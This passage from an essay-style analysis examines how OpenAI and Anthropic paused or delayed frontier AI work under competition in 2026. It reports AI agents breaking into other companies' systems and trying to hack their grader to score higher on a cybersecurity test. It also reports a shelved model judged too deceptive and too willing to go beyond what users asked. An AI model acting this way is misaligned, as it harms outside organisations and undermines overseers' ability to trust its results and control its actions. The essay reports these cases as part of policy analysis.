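In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work while competing with each other and with companies such as Google and Meta. Their decisions were about when to train and release models, and neither company announced weaker rewards for employees or lower optimization pressure in training. The decisions are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a firm can keep weak incentives, but they show how companies behave when caution could lose them customers.

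OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in which a measured goal misdirected its AI agents. In July the agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the agents tried to hack the grader evaluating them. OpenAI says it stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28.

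When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic did not follow at once. Only days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI's restraint is easier to explain than that of a company acting purely for others' benefit, because OpenAI's own systems had caused the harm and it could expect to be held responsible for the next incident.

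On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had described the Astra model as state-of-the-art in areas including software engineering and science. But its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new version was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

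Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI planned to use the same underlying model for later versions, so it lost time and some goodwill but not the whole investment. It also had test results to act on, which it had lacked for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 ChatGPT update. The contrast suggests that adding a measure made it easier to hold back a release.

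Jackson praises the decision but says leaving it to a private company is negligent, because competitors have strong incentives to release their own models while OpenAI waits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about the earlier pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a promise can weaken under competition. From 2023, the policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments did not make sense while competitors raced ahead.

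Nine months later, the company voluntarily delayed training its next model. Amodei announced on November 30 that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, had been moved from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects including alignment. Of these decisions, the transfer comes closest to the multitask problem because it shifted effort directly from one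 task to another.

Forecasters think the delay itself will have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and considers this slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most progress is not held up. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for AI capabilities research during its first 14 days. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

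Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used a model from the same forecasting group, so their figure is not independent support for Lifland's.

A delay that slows progress so little is also weak evidence that a company can sustain restraint when it is a serious disadvantage, though Anthropic may still lose sales if its next model reaches customers six weeks late. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company was using the time for other stages of training that it would have done anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check. Another reader thought Anthropic could slow down because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time in the autumn and Chinese companies were falling behind, so waiting put it at less of a disadvantage.

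Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes Anthropic for not adopting the longer period alone, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should delay unconditionally. Häggström calculates that six generations of models with a 14-day wait would gain only 84 days, even if progress stopped during each wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company that is currently winning set the pace.

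In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI has since argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Companies cannot settle all of this themselves, partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree to, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.
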